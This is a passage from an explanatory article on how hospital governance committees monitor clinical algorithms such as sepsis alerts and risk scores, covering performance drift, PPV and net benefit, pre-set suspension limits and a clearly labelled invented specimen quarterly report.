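# Human oversight and governance reporting for clinical algorithms

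## Clinical algorithms and the people who oversee them

A clinical algorithm is a fixed rule, a statistical score, a machine-learning model or a text-generating system whose output can affect a patient's care. Hospitals use them to flag patients who are getting sicker, read scans, rank people for treatment and draft notes. Human oversight means that specific people check how well an algorithm performs and have the authority to correct it or switch it off. In a hospital or health agency, a governance committee does much of this work and has the power to approve, restrict or suspend clinical algorithms. The committee usually approves an algorithm once, and it then runs for years while the mix of patients shifts, the hospital changes its laboratory supplier and software updates alter the records the algorithm uses.

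The effect has also appeared on a national scale, at the US Veterans Health Administration. Its Care Assessment Needs score estimates the chance of a hospital admission or death within 90 days for more than five million veterans in primary care. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the score for each year from 2016 to 2020 without changing its original coefficients. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were later admitted or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, so by 2020 the score wrongly classed roughly 18,000 more people as high-risk. Performance was steady through the 2018 scores, then fell over a period that included the covid-19 pandemic.

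A software fault can go unnoticed for years. British GPs use QRISK2, a calculator of a person's ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, to help decide whom to offer statins. In 2016 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, investigated the version inside SystmOne, a record system that the company TPP supplies to GP practices. MHRA (2016) reported "code mapping errors", meaning that the software had mistranslated entries from patients' records before passing them to the calculator, making some scores too high and others too low. A letter to GPs on the website of Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, traced the possible errors back to 2009, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about seven years. The formula itself was correct, and GPs who cleared the form and typed in the details by hand got the right score. TPP put the number affected at about 100 patients in each of 2,600 practices,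 according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected*. The MHRA judged the risk to patients to be low.

### Four kinds of clinical algorithm

A deterioration alert scans hospital patients' records and warns staff when a patient is likely to get worse quickly. Many such alerts look for sepsis, organ damage caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the American record-software company Epic, scores every patient in the emergency department or on a ward from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and sends an alert when the score passes a threshold. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic counted 731 hospitals using this version in August 2025.

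An image reader takes a scan or photograph and returns a finding. A common example checks pictures of the retina for damage from diabetes.

An allocation score ranks people for something scarce. In the UK, a score helps decide who on the waiting list is offered a donor liver. When staff use the veterans' score to choose patients for extra support, it serves as a milder kind of allocation score.

A text drafter writes clinical prose, most often by listening to a consultation and producing the note. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run* describes these note-writing tools as perhaps the most common AI product in doctors' offices. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports a national survey in which 31.5% of American hospitals had text-generating AI built into the patient record in 2024, and another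 24.7% planned to add it within a year.

Some algorithms' errors can be discovered much sooner than others'. Staff can check a sepsis alert within days against what happened to the patient. A specialist can check an algorithm's reading of a retinal photograph by examining the photograph again. The outcomes of an allocation score take months or years to appear, and some are never known, because nobody learns how a patient who did not get the liver would have fared with it. A drafted note has no single correct version to compare it with.

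### Three levels of oversight

Clinicians see one case at a time, but they see the whole case. A nurse at the bedside knows things that aren't in the record, and can override the algorithm by rejecting or ignoring its output. Overriding is the only check that can stop a wrong output before it reaches the patient.

The governance committee sees few or no patients, but it tracks how many alerts went out each quarter, how many were right, and whether either figure has changed. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes how UW Health in Wisconsin came to have such a committee. The health system began with a separate working group for each algorithm, found that nobody had an overview, and set up a central committee with a sub-committee for each application. The central committee's members include clinicians,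 data scientists, IT staff and a law professor with expertise in ethics. By 2022 the committees had overseen ten deployments and two retirements. One limitation described in the paper is that the committee may never learn of algorithms that are built into larger products and that vendors do not market as algorithms.

A committee also needs someone who can answer its questions about an algorithm. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for algorithms in heart medicine, recommends a named clinical owner alongside the institutional body. It leaves responsibility for local oversight with the institution, even when a vendor supplies the documents and updates. From here on, "owner" means the person who is accountable to the committee for one algorithm and its reports.

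The workload of these committees has grown quickly. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports that Duke Health's committee was following 52 algorithms in 2022. More recently, TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reported that Inova Health in Virginia had about 70 AI features, with a dozen or more arriving each month, and that Mount Sinai in New York had over 100 AI uses live, though some of those are back-office tools. Some hospitals may not be able to keep up. Scientific American quotes Robert Califf, who said while heading the US Food and Drug Administration that he did not believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical setting.

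The regulator and the manufacturer see many sites. A hundred wrong scores spread over seven years would attract little notice in one GP practice, but a quarter of a million across the country are plainly a fault. The regulator and the manufacturer also have powers that no hospital has. The MHRA directed the shutdown of QRISK2 inside SystmOne, as reported in Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. The manufacturer could then repair the software for everyone. But they lack local detail. *From scanner to scalpel*, on AI in radiology and neurosurgery, describes a gap between authorising a product and a particular clinic's readiness to use it, and a regulator's approval cannot close that gap.

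The committee might be unnecessary if careful clinicians caught an algorithm's errors as they reviewed each output. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They asked 48 participants, from final-year medical students to senior physicians, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had proved 96% accurate, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

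Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants reported noticing a decline. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, the figure rose to 37.5%. Participants' accuracy with the system's advice fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to commit to a verdict before seeing the advice, which should have protected them. Their first verdicts stayed about as accurate as before, but their final ones got worse, a sign that they relied too much on the system.

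This was a laboratory task, more than a third of the participants were students, and they had no patient in front of them whose pulse or history might have raised a doubt. On the other hand, few real faults are as obvious as a system that is wrong ten times out of ten. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to spot malfunctions at scale, because they can track shifts across groups of patients.

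### The example alert

The numbers describe a hypothetical hospital and its sepsis alert, called "the example alert" from here on. The hospital admits 10,000 patients a quarter, of whom 500 have sepsis. The alert flags 1,000 patients, 350 of them correctly, so it raises 650 false alarms and misses 150 patients with sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 350 | 650 | 1,000 |
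| Not flagged | 150 | 8,850 | 9,000 |
| All patients | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

So there are 350 true alerts, 650 false alerts, 150 missed cases and 8,850 patients whom the algorithm correctly left alone.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the algorithm flags, here 350 out of 500, or 70%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 8,850 out of 9,500, or 93%. Both group patients by whether they have the condition, which staff do not yet know when an alert goes off. To judge how far to believe the alert, staff need the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 350 out of 1,000, or 35%. The alert rate is the share of all patients whom the algorithm flags, here 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. It is the easiest of the four to obtain because counting alerts requires no diagnosis.

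Suppose that 100 doctors share the 1,000 alerts equally, ten each. A typical doctor will find three or four of the ten correct. If the PPV dropped from 35% to 25%, a serious loss, the typical doctor would find two or three correct. The chance of seeing exactly three correct out of ten is about 25% in both cases, so a doctor with that tally has learned almost nothing about whether the PPV has dropped. The committee, looking at all 1,000 alerts, would see the number of correct alerts fall from 350 to 250. The 150 missed cases triggered no alerts, so doctors had nothing to override.

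A PPV of 35% is respectable for this kind of tool. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study in two Texas emergency departments, cites earlier emergency-department alerts with PPVs from 5.8% to 54% and sensitivities from 10% to 100%.

PPV also depends on how common the condition is, its prevalence, which is 5% in the example:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

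If the number of sepsis cases halves to 250 while sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the algorithm finds 175 cases and raises about 667 false alerts, and its PPV falls from 35% to 21%. Something similar happened to the veterans' score. It always marks the top tenth of patients, and its sensitivity barely moved from about 48% in the yearly figures from Kolla and colleagues. Over the same years, the share of veterans who were admitted or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. That fall alone would have lowered the PPV from about 18% to just over 14%, which accounts for nearly all of the decline. The algorithm was no worse at finding people at risk, but staff working from its list were calling more people who did not need a call.

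### Calibration and ranking

Many algorithms estimate a patient's risk and trigger an alert when it crosses a set threshold. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the rates at which the event occurs. If a sepsis algorithm gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should have sepsis. If only 10 do, the algorithm overstates the risk twofold. Calibration matters most where people act on the number itself, as a GP does with a ten-year heart risk.

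The area under the ROC curve, often shortened to AUC or AUROC, measures how well an algorithm ranks patients by risk. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The example alert, which has one threshold, is a single point on such a curve (70% sensitivity, 7% wrongly flagged). The area is the probability that the algorithm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The area does not measure calibration, because halving every predicted risk would leave the order of the patients, and therefore the area, unchanged.

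An algorithm can therefore rank patients well and still be wrong most times it raises an alert. The area compares one sick patient with one healthy patient, but the example hospital has 19 patients without sepsis for every one with it. The alert wrongly flags only about 7% of the 9,500 patients without sepsis, but that produces 650 false alerts, compared with 350 true ones.

*AI Monitoring*, a blog post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes an algorithm that predicted which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Its area under the curve met the usual standard, and the data science team had no complaints. The oversight committee then asked how often the algorithm was right when it flagged a patient, and learned that most of its flags were wrong.

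Wong and colleagues found the same pattern in the second Epic sepsis algorithm, across 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the algorithm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Area under the curve | Score needed for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
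| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Of the four sites, the score ranked patients best at MetroHealth, yet it still produced four false alerts there for every true one. PPV was highest at Oregon, where the score ranked patients less well but sepsis was more than three times as common. A threshold of 14 at Michigan performed like a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different alert.

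A committee also cannot rely on the manufacturer's figure. Epic reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites for the first version of its algorithm. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside studies covering 922,754 patients and found an area of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

The area under the curve can mislead the committee if it is the only measure they monitor, even when it is calculated from local data. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* followed algorithms that predicted death after surgery. About 1% of patients died. When the pandemic changed which patients had surgery, the trade-off between PPV and sensitivity worsened drastically, but the area under the curve hardly changed for at least one type of algorithm.

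## Deciding in advance which outputs are unacceptable

Suppose the PPV of the example alert falls from 35% to 28%. One committee might keep using the alert because it still finds most patients with sepsis, while another might switch it off. The fall is a warning sign, an indicator that can change before anyone confirms harm, but nobody can tell whether it matters until the committee has decided the lowest PPV it will accept. That decision sets a limit, a value fixed before use that obliges someone to act once it is crossed. A hospital cannot count on the manufacturer to supply one. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after release.

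### Five kinds of unacceptable output

Some outputs contradict clinical knowledge. If a patient is already in septic shock, with dangerously low blood pressure, and a sepsis algorithm puts them in its lowest risk band, the output is wrong however accurate the algorithm is on average. The UK's liver allocation score has produced implausible results for some patients with cancer.

An error rate can also rise above what the committee agreed to, as it would if the system in the example raised 900 false alerts instead of the expected 650. Counting errors requires first defining them. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications*, a trial protocol for patients recovering from heart bypass surgery, defines two kinds of failure. The system fails if it raises no high-risk alert in the 48 hours before a serious complication or unplanned readmission, or if it keeps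 raising such alerts for a patient who shows no sign of getting worse.

A good average can hide poor performance for one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the 500 sepsis patients are over 85, and the alert catches only 50 of them but 300 of the other 400. Its overall sensitivity is still 70%. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2022) describes a committee at UC Davis Health in California that asks about accuracy and calibration in vulnerable groups before it approves a model. Of the 20 models the committee had assessed, it withdrew one over questions about the fairness of its variables.

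An output that is fine for one purpose may be unacceptable for another. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives the example of an algorithm that reads electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart. Its intended use is to prompt an ultrasound scan of the heart. A doctor who starts heart-failure drugs based on the output alone is acting outside that use, even if the algorithm was right. A change of setting can also make an output unacceptable, for example when a general practice adopts a threshold that suits a referral hospital.

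An output can also be missing or late. A sepsis alert that arrives two hours after the doctor has started antibiotics is useless, though an auditor might later count it as correct. *High Time for Pathology AI* includes delay and availability among the things a department should monitor. Staff may not notice an outage, because they also see no alerts when no patient has sepsis.

### Asthma and pneumonia

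In the mid-1990s a research project trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used it to decide on admissions would have sent asthma patients home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

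The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could read in this way. On one dataset they reached an area under the curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and they knew ways to repair it. They rejected the networks because they could not tell what else was wrong with them. Pregnant women, for instance, might also receive aggressive treatment and so look low-risk. The project went ahead with logistic regression, where correcting the asthma rule meant changing a single weight. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of readable model to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. It again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain.

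Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, argue that changing the weight does not address the real fault. The model estimated a patient's chance of survival with the usual hospital care, while its users wanted to know the chance of survival at home. The original researchers had openly assumed that the two would be similar for low-risk patients, but later accounts overlooked this. According to *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023), the doctors needed the risk of death if every patient received the same quality of care. Whether the output is acceptable depends on how it is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers, but not for choosing treatment.

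Testing the model's accuracy on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because their records would contain the same pattern. Someone with clinical knowledge has to write down beforehand which outputs would be unacceptable. For an algorithm that guides admission, one rule might be that adding asthma to a patient's record must never lower the predicted risk. A data scientist can check this by changing only that entry in test records.

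### When one case is too many

A committee that runs a sepsis alert has to accept some false alerts, because early sepsis looks like many other illnesses and the software can't catch it without them. But calculating a patient's score from somebody else's blood results benefits no patient, so the committee has no reason to accept any errors of that kind.

*Policy Cards* (2025), a proposal for writing an AI system's rules in a form that software can enforce, separates automatic failures from measures with targets in an example about triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The system fails automatically if it issues a diagnosis or prescription by itself, or triages a patient without vital signs. Any of these failures triggers the plan for rolling the system back. Other measures have targets over 30 days. For example, clinicians should later judge 90% of the system's escalations to have been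 warranted.

The list of events that must never occur should be short. If it includes things that happen every week for harmless reasons, the committee will either keep switching the algorithm off or stop taking the list seriously.

### A floor for PPV

For errors that the committee tolerates up to a rate, it needs some way to choose the rate. Net benefit offers one, by putting true and false alerts on a single scale:

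Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p)

TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts, N the number of patients, and p the lowest probability of disease at which acting is worthwhile. In *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016) derive p by asking a urologist how many men he would biopsy to find one aggressive prostate cancer. If he answers ten, he accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. So p is 10%, and each unnecessary biopsy counts for 1/9 of a cancer found.

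If the committee will likewise accept nine false alerts for one true alert, the example alert has a net benefit of 0.035 − 0.065 × 1/9, or about 0.028. Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so the alert is worth as much as one that would find 28 cases of sepsis in every 1,000 admissions with no false alarms.

Net benefit is zero when TP × (1 − p) = FP × p, which rearranges to TP/(TP + FP) = p. The left-hand side is the PPV, so the lowest acceptable PPV is p. With p at 10%, an alert whose PPV is below 10% does more harm than good by the committee's valuation.

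| False alerts accepted per true alert | p, the floor for PPV | Net benefit of the example alert |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 0.032 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.028 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.019 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.003 |

The alert is worth having at every value of p in the table, though only barely at the last, so members who disagree about p may still agree about the alert.

A model that clears the PPV floor must also beat the policy of treating everyone, according to Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*. Their 2016 paper gives an example of a test that fails this comparison. Among 100 men with raised levels of a prostate marker, 25 had aggressive cancer, and a new blood test picked out 72 men, of whom 22 had it. That is a PPV of 31%, three times the 10% floor. Yet the test's net benefit was 16.4%, slightly below the 16.7% from a biopsy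 for every man, because the three missed cancers outweighed the 25 unnecessary biopsies avoided. A PPV limit also needs a sensitivity limit beside it, because a model can meet the PPV limit and still miss most cases. An alert that flagged only 20 patients a quarter and was right about ten would have a PPV of 50% but miss 490 of the 500 cases.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a review of 32 measures, lists a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, among the few that are essential to report. But net benefit gives every false alert the same weight, whereas on a ward the tenth false alert of a shift may do more damage than the first, because by then the nurses have stopped looking. *From Sentiment to Signal* suggests that the clinical team agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its example, a 20-bed intensive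 care unit accepts two alerts a day and requires at least one in three to be worth acting on. This means a PPV of at least 33%, far stricter than a floor of 10%.

The formula also assumes that someone acts on every alert. Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, calculate how much benefit remains when resources are limited. If the example hospital's staff could see only half of the flagged patients, picked at random, the net benefit would halve.

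The alert also gets credit for patients the nurses had already recognised. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, on end-of-life care, corrects for this by allowing that a patient may receive the right care without an alert. If staff had already spotted 200 of the 350 true cases, the example alert's net benefit would drop from 0.028 to 0.008. Harms are also unevenly distributed. A needless course of antibiotics is riskier for some patients than for others, and a hospital-wide total does not show whether one group bears most of the errors.

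### Writing the limits down

Many of these problems can go into a hazard log, a list of the ways an algorithm could hurt a patient. Each entry gives the likely cause, the severity of the harm, the safeguard and the person responsible. For the example alert, one entry might cover a change in the units the laboratory uses to report lactate, a blood marker that often rises in sepsis. The algorithm would then read the values as too low and fail to flag patients with sepsis. Such a mix-up is realistic, since Lasko and colleagues note that a single dataset can contain results in different units, some of them mislabelled. The safeguard is to check the units whenever the laboratory changes its systems, and a limit on sensitivity may catch errors that the check misses.

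Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, recommend publishing a safety case, a document showing, with evidence, how the organisation manages such risks. They also call for a clear definition of "failure", including how far performance may fall below its best, and a plan for removing the algorithm safely.

A monitoring plan sets out how people will measure all this. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, which is about the boards that approve research on people, would have the plan specify the measures, how often to take them, who reviews them, and the thresholds for changing, suspending or ending use. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists what the criteria might cover:

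- worse calibration
- disparities between patient groups
- a greater burden of false positives
- clinically important missed cases
- harmful action taken because of an output
- changes in data quality or in how the software behaves

The list is useful for finding gaps, but its criteria contain no numbers. The committee still has to decide how much deterioration is "material" and which disparities are "unacceptable." *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* advises justifying each tolerance by the algorithm's intended use and the clinical harm at stake.

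*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends a warning threshold and a stop threshold. For the example alert, which the hospital has approved for adults only, a committee might write the following. The numbers are invented, and the baselines are the alert's performance at the start of local use.

| Measure or event | Investigate | Suspend |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (baseline 35%) | Below 30% in a quarter | Below 20% in a quarter |
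| Sensitivity (baseline 70%) | Below 60% in a quarter | Below 50% in a quarter |
| Performance in one patient group | Sensitivity 10 points below that of other patients | PPV below 10%, for that group only |
| Late or missing scores | More than 2% of alerts over 15 minutes late | No scores for four hours |
| Lowest risk band for a patient in septic shock | One case | A second case, or no cause found within two days |
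| Use on a children's ward | – | One case, for that ward only |

Both PPV limits are well above the 10% floor to allow for alert fatigue and other drawbacks that the formula omits. An alert that finds fewer than half of sepsis cases might still do some good, but staff who trust it could be falsely reassured when it doesn't fire. The table does not show whether a quarterly result of 29% reflects chance or a real decline, which requires statistical control limits. It also does not explain how the hospital can safely suspend an alert once a limit is crossed.

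### Are fixed limits arbitrary?

The limits are somewhat arbitrary, but clinical reasons can rule out most of the possible figures. Patients are no worse off at a PPV of 29.9% than at 30.1%, and another hospital might reasonably choose 25%. The urologist in the 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues refuses to biopsy anyone with a risk below 5%, because that is about the rate of aggressive cancer among all 70-year-olds and because roughly 4% of biopsies cause an infection. He also cannot imagine many patients refusing a biopsy at a risk above 20%.

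A slightly arbitrary limit set in advance is better than one chosen after the results are in, because people can adjust the later one to fit the results. Imagine that the alert's PPV is 35%, 32%, 29% and 26% over four quarters. Each drop is small enough to blame on chance or a hard winter, and an owner who fought to get the alert installed will be tempted to explain it that way. A committee that compares each quarter only with the previous one may never act, but one that set a minimum of 30% at the start must investigate in the third quarter. Morley and colleagues similarly argue that developers should define an algorithm's intended outcomes before building it, preferably in public, so that they cannot later substitute more convenient ones.

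Limits go out of date. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds and statistical baselines at set intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes to the system. But a committee that reset its baseline every quarter to match the latest figures would still let its standards slip gradually. It is safer to record a reason for each change, such as a new laboratory test or a new group of patients, and to make the change before the next results arrive.

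A sound limit can also be crossed when nothing is wrong with the algorithm. If sepsis cases halved and the example alert's PPV fell to 21% as a result, the committee would have to investigate under the limits in the table. It would find that sepsis had become less common and that the software had no fault. The alert would keep running during the investigation because 21% is still above the limit for suspension.

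## The regular report to the governance committee

A limit of 30% on the example alert's PPV has no effect until someone counts the alerts, finds out which flagged patients had sepsis, and gives the result to people who can act on it. The committee gets this information from a regular report on each algorithm. A mistake at any step from the hospital's records to the committee's meeting can lead to a wrong decision.

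### From raw logs to a decision

The alert's software logs every score with the patient, the time and the software version. At the end of the quarter, a data analyst extracts the log and matches it with patients' diagnoses. Inconsistent naming in hospital records makes this difficult. Sandhu, Sendak and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating health system innovation*, report that a team at Duke found 14 names related to creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, in the health system's records. An analyst who searched for only one of them could miss many results. The analyst also needs a fixed definition of sepsis. If one report relies on billing codes and the next on doctors' reading of the notes, the PPV can change even if the alert has not.

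A second person then reruns the query, compares the number of admissions with the hospital's own count, and reads a sample of patients' notes. This person should not work for the owner. Duke Health's *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024), a draft form for algorithms already in use, lists a similar review of a small, representative group of patients. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that one team run an algorithm and a separate team oversee it, with no overlap if possible. The team that runs it needs someone who knows the clinical work and someone who knows the software, even if a vendor supplied the product.

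Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that outsiders interview everyone involved and examine the results. They have tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's housing tool, but not in a hospital.

The owner signs the report, explains anything unusual and asks the committee for a decision. The explanation should be separate from the figures so that members can form their own view before reading it.

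The committee's minutes should record the decision, the reasons for it, the software version it covers, who must do what by when, and the date of the next report. If members keep an algorithm running after it has crossed a limit, they need to write down why. Otherwise their successors won't know whether the members made an exception or overlooked the problem. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* also advises hospitals to keep their own record of the version in use, independent of the vendor's.

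### What the owner, the committee and the board need

The example alert flags about 77 patients a week, of whom about 27 have sepsis. The owner's weekly view should mainly show figures that don't depend on a diagnosis, such as how many patients the alert scored and flagged, how many alerts were late, and what incidents staff reported. If the number of flagged patients fell from 77 to 5, the owner should call the IT department that day, long before anyone could work out the PPV. Some limits, such as a maximum of four hours without a score, need an automatic alarm because a weekly check would be too slow.

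The committee's monthly or quarterly report adds four things to the weekly view: confirmed diagnoses, a comparison with the baseline, results for different groups of patients and a request for a decision.

The board needs to know how many algorithms the hospital uses, which ones crossed a limit or caused serious harm, which ones the committee suspended, and whether any actions are overdue. It does not need the PPV of every algorithm. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) describes the governance of predictive models as an emerging priority for boards. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a chapter of an online handbook, proposes a quarterly report to executives and an annual one to the board. The committee also needs a way to tell senior leaders about serious harm without waiting for the next report.

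### A specimen report

This report is invented, like the alert itself. The limits are those the committee set in the previous section.

**Sepsis alert, adult wards: April to June (invented specimen)**

| Line | This quarter | Baseline or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Version in use | 4.1, same threshold. The laboratory replaced its lactate analyser on 4 May; units checked that day | 4.1 |
| Patients and outputs | 10,000 admissions; 1,100 flagged (11%) | 10,000; 1,000 flagged (10%) |
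| PPV | 31% (325 of the 1,040 flagged patients with a settled diagnosis) | Baseline 35%; investigate below 30% |
| Sensitivity | 68% (325 of 480) | Baseline 70%; investigate below 60% |
| Results by patient group | Sensitivity 53% in patients over 85 (50 of 95), 71% in others (275 of 385) | Baseline 67% and 71%; investigate a 10-point gap |
| Overrides | 520 alerts dismissed (47%), 31 of them for patients with sepsis | 42% dismissed |
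| Incidents | One delayed treatment after a dismissed alert; one near miss | – |
| Missing data | 200 admissions never scored (2%), six with sepsis; 15 alerts over 15 minutes late (1.4%) | 1% never scored; investigate if over 2% of alerts are late |
| Outcomes not yet known | 60 flagged patients, eight of them over 85 | – |
| Limits crossed | Investigate: sensitivity in patients over 85 | – |
| Actions still open | Retrain night staff on dismissing alerts: due 31 May, overdue | – |
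| Decision requested | Investigate missed cases in patients over 85 and report by 30 September. Keep the alert on, with nurses screening these patients by hand twice a day | – |
| Prepared by | Data analyst; checked by an analyst from the oversight team; signed by the owner on 28 July | – |

The report lists the software version first because the other figures may mean little without it. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2026) describes an update to software that measures lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan. When staff compared scans that both versions had analysed, the nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to change the follow-up. If the version changes mid-quarter, the report should give separate figures for each version.

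The report should give patient numbers beside percentages, especially for small groups. The sensitivity of 53% in patients over 85 is based on only 95 patients, and nine more correct alerts would have brought the group back within the limit. The committee should still investigate, as it agreed to do, but it can't yet conclude that the alert has deteriorated for older patients.

The six patients with sepsis who never received a score count as missed cases. Leaving them out would raise the sensitivity by only about one percentage point here. But if the alert had stopped working on a whole ward, leaving out the unscored patients would hide the failure.

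The 60 unsettled diagnoses matter more. If none of those patients had sepsis, the final PPV would be 325 out of 1,100, or 29.5%, which is below the limit. If all of them had it, the PPV would be 385 out of 1,100, or 35%, the same as the baseline. The PPV will reach 30% if at least five of them had sepsis. Nearly a third of the settled cases were sepsis, so the PPV will probably stay above the limit, though the cases that take longest to settle may differ from the rest. The owner should send the committee the final figure as soon as it is ready. The eight unsettled patients over 85 are too few to close the gap in sensitivity.

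More overrides could mean that the alerts have become less accurate or that tired staff have stopped reading them. Staff can also ignore an algorithm altogether. Sandhu and colleagues describe a Duke tool that identified heart-attack patients who could safely stay out of intensive care. Emergency doctors overwhelmingly ignored it, saying they did not need a tool to tell them how to do their job. They also had to enter the data by hand, while the benefits went to the intensive care unit. A committee that saw only the tool's accuracy would not have known that most doctors were ignoring it.

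Incident counts depend on whether staff realise that an algorithm played a part. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary patient-safety reports. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the investigation. Joyce and colleagues note that patients often cannot see these algorithms, so a quarter without reported incidents is only weak evidence of safety.

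The report should request a decision specific enough for the committee to refuse. Asking the committee only to "note the report" would leave nobody responsible for the missed cases in older patients.

### Four published schemes

In Duke Health's Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight scheme, a central committee and three subcommittees follow each algorithm from development into use. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), another draft form, covers the stage before launch. The team's monitoring plan should include measures of performance, fairness, data quality and use; a recommended frequency; and criteria for updating or retiring the algorithm. Once the algorithm is in use, the team returns with a current monitoring report and a recommendation.

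*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, likens Duke's checkpoints to regulatory stop points. But *AEGIS* classes Duke's monitoring as "periodic human review" and lists no specified method for Duke to detect gradual changes in the data. Its comparison is not neutral, because the paper promotes an automated alternative.

At the University of Wisconsin, the sub-committee for each algorithm continues to meet for years after launch. It reports to the central committee, which reports to the health system's clinical and informatics leaders. The UC Davis committee concentrates on approval. When Williams and colleagues described it, the committee had approved 14 of the 20 models it had assessed, some on condition of a successful pilot. It asks teams in advance how and when they will measure a model's impact, but the published framework sets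 no interval for later reports.

The Royal College of Radiologists cannot switch off a department's software, but its guidance asks each UK department to name someone responsible for monitoring it and regularly updating the clinical director. That person should check whether staff use the software as intended, whether it processes all the relevant scans promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.

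| Scheme | What the reports cover | Frequency | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | Performance, clinical impact, use, risks and benefits, review of patients' notes | The team recommends one before launch | Checkpoints at which the committee can stop an algorithm |
| Wisconsin | Accuracy, alert rate, patient outcomes, criteria for re-evaluation | Set in advance to suit each algorithm | Endorses first use and continued use |
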